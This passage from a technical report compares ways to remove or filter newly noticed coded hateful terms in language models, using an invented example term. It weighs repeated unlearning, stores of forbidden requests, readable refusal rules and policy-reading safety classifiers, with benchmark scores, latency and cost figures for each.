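The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The forgetting and retention scores compare the treated model with one that never trained on the forgotten texts, and 1 means a perfect match. A model that produces nonsense therefore scores 0 on both. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the comparison model scored 66.0% on it.

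| Method | Forgetting, 60 requests | Retention, 60 requests | Forgetting, 300 requests | Retention, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2% |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% |

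Wuerkaixi and colleagues' remedy is ALKN, which adjusts how strongly it unlearns each request and steers different requests towards different weights. FIT did better after 300 requests and preserved nearly all the model's general knowledge, although its scores still declined. FIT's most important step was choosing the method to suit each request. Without it, FIT's forgetting score after 300 requests was 0.14.

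These requests were much smaller than a request to remove a coded term would be. The benchmark contains 600 texts, including those the model should keep, so each of the 300 requests covered fewer than two texts on average. A request about "thimble" might cover hundreds of texts.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to stop later updates from disturbing earlier ones. A layer multiplies its input, x, by a matrix of weights, W. After each request, their method stores the main directions of the inputs that the forgotten texts produced, as the columns of a matrix V. If G is the change that the next request calls for, the developer applies only

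G(I − VVᵀ)

If an earlier input x lies entirely within the stored directions, this change multiplied by x is zero, so the layer's output for x stays the same. The method can be added to most kinds of unlearning. The table gives usefulness scores for two versions of Llama 3.2 after five requests, each covering two invented authors.

| Unlearning method | 1B, alone | 1B, with projection | 3B, alone | 3B, with projection |
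|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.599 | | 0.667 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.224 | 0.566 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.456 | 0.571 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.056 | 0.477 |

The projection prevented the worst collapses, though with NPO the larger model also forgot somewhat less. ALKN did very badly here, scoring 0.004 for usefulness on the smaller model. In Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own tests, on the same collection of invented authors, it had kept 0.453 out of 0.524. A remedy may not work as well on a new model as it did in the paper that introduced it.

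The projection has two limits that matter for coded terms. Its guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases of the forgotten texts, and each request leaves less room for new updates. In these tests, each request could use up to 256 directions per layer, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could be full after eight requests. Even before then, a request would have little effect if its inputs lay mostly within the stored directions. This might happen with hostile posts that reuse the old sentences with a new tailoring word.

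Most tests of continual unlearning delete facts about real or invented people, and the rest mainly delete school science, books or news articles. Even the "harmful" third of Xu and colleagues' benchmark consists of synthetic texts such as rumours. None of these experiments removed one kind of hateful speech after another, so the results indicate how the methods degrade a model, but not how well they would remove contempt.

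### Keeping the list outside the model

Bae and colleagues avoid the damage by working without changing the model's weights. Before releasing the model, they train a separate program to turn questions into lists of numbers, placing paraphrases close together and questions that look alike but differ in meaning far apart. To make the system forget something, the developer stores the numbers for a request about it. The system then refuses to answer any prompt that is close enough to a stored request.

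Adding a request to forget took 0.04 seconds, and checking a prompt took about 0.01 seconds. After three rounds of forgetting invented authors, the score for how well the system's answers matched the correct ones fell from 0.509 to 0.043 on the forgotten facts, and from 0.973 to 0.961 on the facts it was meant to keep. The test questions were paraphrases of the stored ones, so the system wasn't just matching strings. But the longest test had ten rounds, and Bae and colleagues acknowledge that real requests could number in the thousands or millions.

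The training on look-alike questions might help the system separate hostile posts about thimbles from sewing instructions. The bigger difficulty is that the system checks only the prompt. If a user enters an innocent opening and the model continues it with an insult about thimbles, the prompt contains nothing to match.

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a system that stores readable rules. The system sorts the examples in a request into groups by topic, and a language model writes one refusal rule for each group. A developer can then discard the examples. When a prompt arrives, the system checks whether it is near any group. If it is, the system uses a language model to determine whether any of the nearest rules applies.

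With Llama-3-8B, the system refused 93–97% of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and 3.1% of ordinary MMLU questions. Without the first check, it refused 27.4% of the MMLU questions. Checking an ordinary question took about 45 milliseconds, and checking one that reached the rules took 116–204 milliseconds. In a test with 20 successive requests, adding new rules hardly changed refusals under the old rules.

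For coded terms, readable rules have an advantage over a store of numbers because people can check and edit them. A developer could write that "thimbles" sometimes means the Velmari, and a Velmari reader could point out what the rule gets wrong. If young Velmari reclaim the word, the developer can delete or rewrite the rule that day. Restoring a word that a model has unlearned requires more training.

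### Removal or filtering

Bae and colleagues call their approach "behavioural unlearning", in contrast to "parametric" unlearning, which changes the model's weights. This report has defined removal-based methods as those that change the weights or the training data, so neither their system nor Pan and Wang's qualifies. Both are filters with lists that are easy to update. Pan and Wang say that the knowledge remains in the weights.

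They also argue that methods that change weights often only suppress knowledge, which further training can recover. The earlier evidence on DPO supports this claim. When people can reach a model only through the developer's service, the distinction may matter little, since they can't switch off the filter or retrain the model.

When a model's weights are public, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's filter. Unlearning changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain in downloaded copies, though retraining can partly undo them. But it covers only the terms removed before the download, because the developer can't update copies that other people already have.

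### Classifiers that read a policy

A traditional toxicity classifier is trained on labelled examples and has to be retrained when the rules change. Some newer classifiers take the rules as input each time they are used. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open model that takes a written policy and a text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. OpenAI recommends it for new or changing harms and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and both conditions apply to a new coded term.

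OpenAI uses a similar tool internally and can change the tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, the tool's reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to a text at once and get all of them right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for the internal tool. The test is strict, but a developer dealing with dozens of codes in current use would also need many rules to work together.

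Newer systems are smaller. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-weight classifier that takes policies in plain language and runs on a single 16 GB graphics card. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another classifier that accepts custom policies. Letting it reason before classifying raised its F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a policy for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on one for films, so a developer would have to test both settings for each policy.

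*Iris Content Guard* (2026) instead teaches its classifier the policy during training, because reading a long policy for every text takes a lot of computation, even when the system reuses some of the work. Each check then takes less computation, but developers have to retrain the classifier when the policy changes.

The best independent test so far is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave general-purpose models the rules of the social network Bluesky, about 3,000 words, and compared the models' verdicts with their own on 4,000 posts. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Gemini found about two-thirds of the harmful posts, but nearly half the posts it flagged were harmless. These figures are rough because fewer than 30 of the random posts were harmful.

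Detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving Gemini examples of past decisions instead of detailed rules worked about as well (F1 of 0.59) but cost roughly three times as much. Llama Guard, a model built for safety classification, had an F1 of only 0.14, well below the general model it was made from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. A classifier given a policy doesn't necessarily follow it. One way to check is to delete the rule about thimbles and see whether the verdict on a hostile post changes.

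None of these tests measured what happens when a developer adds a definition of one new coded term. The closest evidence is Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs. They could steer only the systems that took a policy in the prompt, and even there the definitions mostly changed the explanations. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that apply rules supplied in the prompt, describes systematic testing of this ability as largely unexplored. Supplying rules in the prompt is therefore well established as a faster way to update a system, but not as a way to improve its decisions about new coded terms.

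Length is also a problem. If each of 60 current terms needs a 50-word definition with examples of innocent use, the list alone will be as long as Bluesky's whole policy. Pan and Wang's approach of looking up only the nearest rules would help.

A policy-reading classifier can also speed up removal by picking out hostile posts for a forget set or for deletion from the next round of training data. With the most detailed policy, Gemini cost about $49 for the 4,000 posts, some with images, or 1.2 cents each. Classifying a million posts that contain "thimble" would cost about $12,000, which a large developer could afford. Classifying a billion web pages would cost $12 million, so it makes sense to search for the word first and classify only the pages that contain it.

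### Choosing between them

| Approach | Adding a noticed term | Cost while running | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated unlearning | Minutes of training, then weeks of testing | None | Stays in the weights, but retraining can partly undo it |
| Store of forbidden requests | 0.04 seconds | About 0.01 seconds per prompt | Anyone can leave it out |
| Refusal rules | Writing a rule, no training | About 0.05–0.2 seconds per prompt | Anyone can leave them out |
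| Policy-reading classifier | Writing a definition | A second model reads each text | Anyone can leave it out |

The three approaches that don't change the model's weights also need testing, since a careless rule about thimbles could block sewing questions. But a mistake in one of them is easier to reverse and can't damage the model's other abilities.

All four depend on someone noticing the term. A classifier that reads a policy depends on this a little less, because a general rule against demeaning minorities might catch the openly hostile posts about thimbles, though probably not the innocent-looking ones.

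When the developer controls the service, it makes sense to add a rule as soon as someone confirms a term, then unlearn many terms together in a later round. In the invented example, this would cut the time to removal from two months to a week and reduce the number of uncovered terms from 40 to about 22. Finding terms a month sooner would reduce it by another ten.
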